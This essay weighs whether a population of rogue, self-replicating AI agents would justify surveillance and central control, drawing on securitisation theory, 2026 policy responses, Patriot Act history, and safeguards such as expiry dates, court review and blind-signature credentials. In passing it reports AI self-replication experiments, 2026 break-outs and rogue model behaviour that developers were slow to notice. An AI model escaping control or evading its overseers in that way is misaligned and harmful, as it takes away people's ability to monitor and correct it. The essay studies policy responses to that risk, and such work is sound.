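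Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes. The world also has no reliable way to solve global problems that need cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that almost any act will appeal to somebody. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. One remedy he considers is surveillance thorough enough for the police to intervene before anyone uses a devastating technology. He warns that such surveillance could also support a tyranny, and he does not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true.

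An open-weight model that can copy itself has something in common with the household bomb, because one person could release it. If n people try, and the authorities stop each one with probability s, then

P(no release) = sⁿ

If authorities had a 95% chance of stopping each of 20 attempted releases, they would have only about a 36% chance of stopping all of them. To raise that overall chance to 95%, they would need about a 99.7% chance of stopping each one. That would probably require close surveillance of anyone who could run a capable model.

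The argument justifies such surveillance only if a single release would be devastating, which the self-replication experiments and break-outs of 2026 do not show. If a rogue population is more likely to become the "roaches of the internet", the authorities can tolerate some releases and concentrate on slowing its growth, and imperfect checks are enough for that. The case for surveillance would be stronger if models that could kill millions of people became free to download. But surveillance of everyone would also increase the risk of a concentration of power, so to be justified it would have to prevent more harm than it made possible.

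### Securitisation and the record so far

Political scientists use the term "securitisation" for the process by which a threat becomes a reason to suspend normal limits. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe how a leader declares that something threatens the survival of the state or the public, and an audience accepts that this justifies measures outside ordinary politics. Until the audience accepts this, the leader has only attempted securitisation. The threat may be real or imaginary, since the theory concerns how people come to treat it as an emergency.

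Burnham's warning in November had some of these features. He spoke of a "dangerous tipping point" (Self, *Burnham*, 2026) and had just received an alarming letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute's leaders wrote that nobody knows how to make a model act consistently as its developers intend (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). But Burnham proposed an international agreement, cybersecurity reviews and legislation, which are all part of normal politics.

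The American government changed its position less, moving from rejecting most regulation to accepting voluntary rules. Earlier in 2026, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios had said AI could not flourish under "bureaucracies and centralized control" (Common Dreams). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* lists rogue behaviour by AI models among the developments that made the administration reconsider. But in September, Trump told the United Nations that he would resist attempts to rein in AI. At the accord's announcement, the vice president still praised working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

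Security powers can also grow without a dramatic speech, and the political scientist Didier Bigo argues that they often do so through the routine work of police, intelligence agencies and other professionals. The United States shows some signs of this. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force that agreed on the December deadlines. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects that the government's voluntary process for reviewing advanced models is confidential, even though it gives officials priority access to those models.

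However, much of this began before the break-outs. In May, the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). An executive order of 2 June called for classified tests of AI models (AGORA, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). The White House had also proposed overriding state AI laws without creating a new federal regulator (AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That would move authority to Washington but leave companies with fewer rules to follow.

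The record of 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that rogue agents lead to central control. The new measures were voluntary or only proposed, and none of them covered computing power or identity. If anything, the accord left more of the important decisions with six companies. But the record is also only weak evidence that central control won't happen, because the incidents killed nobody and involved no lasting population of rogue agents. Governments may respond very differently to an attack that cuts off a city's electricity.

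### US surveillance law after 2001

Emergency powers can become permanent, as some did in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days later, on 26 October. Congress set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

Section 215 was one of the two that remained temporary. It let the FBI ask a secret court to order companies to hand over business records for terrorism investigations. From 2006, the court interpreted it to allow the National Security Agency to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who had called whom and when, mostly for people who were not suspected of anything. The public learned about the programme in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked a court order.

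In 2014, the government's Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the bulk collection programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Congress had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it the next month. Section 215's expanded powers, originally limited to about four years, lasted more than 18 before expiring in March 2020, when Congress failed to agree on another extension.

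This supports the claim that emergency powers outlast emergencies, but the expiry dates forced Congress to return to Section 215 several times, and one of them ended its expanded powers. They took a long time to have an effect because the programme was secret for its first seven years, so voters and most experts could not discuss what Congress was extending. Some emergency powers end roughly on schedule. Most of the temporary provisions in Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 expired within two years, as restrictions became unpopular and the disease became less deadly.

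Nobody could prove that the last rogue agent was gone, so a law written to expire "when the emergency ends" might never expire. In this respect, a rogue population would be more like terrorism than the pandemic.

### Designs that limit the danger

A law could instead set a fixed expiry date and make renewal depend on published results, such as how many rogue agents the checks had stopped and how many honest customers they had wrongly rejected. This would give opponents a set date to challenge the checks and some evidence to use. It would not guarantee a careful decision, since Congress made most of the Patriot Act's temporary powers permanent when they first came up for renewal.

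Courts can review individual decisions between renewals. The court that approved the phone programme normally heard only from the government, and an ordinary appeals court that heard both sides found the programme unlawful. A judge deciding whether to cut off a suspected host should therefore hear from someone who argues for the customer. If a server was attacking a hospital, officials could disconnect it before a judge had ruled, as long as the order lapsed after a day or two unless a judge approved it.

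Governments can also divide the powers. Cloud companies could keep their own customer records, so there would be no central register, and officials could request one customer's details at a time. One agency might investigate suspected hosts, and another would have to approve any shutdown. The two agencies should not rely on copies of the same AI model.

Customers could prove that they had passed an identity check without revealing who they were. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose credentials of this kind for showing that an online account belongs to a real person. One way to build them is a blind signature, a method that the cryptographer David Chaum introduced in the 1980s. In a simplified version, the issuer has a public key (n, e) and a private key d:

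1. The customer chooses a random serial number m and a random disguise r, and sends the issuer m·rᵉ.
2. The issuer checks the customer's identity and signs the disguised number, which gives (m·rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ·r. (All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by n.)
3. The customer divides by r and is left with mᵈ, a valid signature on m.
4. A cloud company uses the public key to check that mᵈ matches m.

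The issuer knows the customer but has never seen m, while the cloud company sees m but doesn't know the customer. Even if they compared records, they couldn't use the numbers to link m to the customer. The cloud company can still limit how much computing a customer can buy with each serial number.

This protects privacy but weakens security somewhat, since people could sell their credentials to a rogue population and investigators would have trouble finding the sellers. A compromise is to attach an encrypted copy of the customer's identity that can be read only if a court and an independent agency both supply their keys. The issuer also remains powerful, because it can refuse someone a credential. Several competing issuers would reduce that power, but rogue agents could then get credentials through the most careless one.

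### The case for more control

Weak government may be the larger risk. In August, Transformer argued that policy solutions to rogue AI were "still nonexistent". It noted that the White House's voluntary review process reportedly did not require companies to test a model for safety before using it internally, and that powerful models would become harder to monitor and contain. The September accord addresses some of the same issues, but companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it. Companies are supposed to police themselves, yet developers took days or months to notice some of the summer's incidents.

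A lack of ordinary rules could make extraordinary ones more likely. If a rogue population caused a disaster, a government with no customer checks, reporting duties or tested shutdown procedures would have to invent them in a panic. Legislators had only weeks to consider the Patriot Act. Legislators who wrote limited AI rules before a disaster would have more time to debate the role of judges and expiry dates. Limited rules could lead to broader ones, but a government starting with none could go much further in an emergency.

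Some protection doesn't need central control. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of life, as accidents are in other complex systems, and therefore recommends that individuals, companies, infrastructure operators and local governments prepare to withstand them and recover. For example, a water company that can run its pumps by hand is less vulnerable to rogue agents, hostile states and a misaligned system of its own, and this manual backup gives nobody new power over others. Such preparation would not shrink a rogue population, but it would weaken the claim that only sweeping powers could keep people safe.

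Based on the evidence from 2026, checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power seem worth having if courts supervise the checks and they expire on a fixed date. They would make it harder for a rogue AI population to grow, without affecting most people's accounts. Monitoring everyone who uses a computer would do more against the last few agents, but it would be justified only if those agents were far more dangerous than any seen so far.
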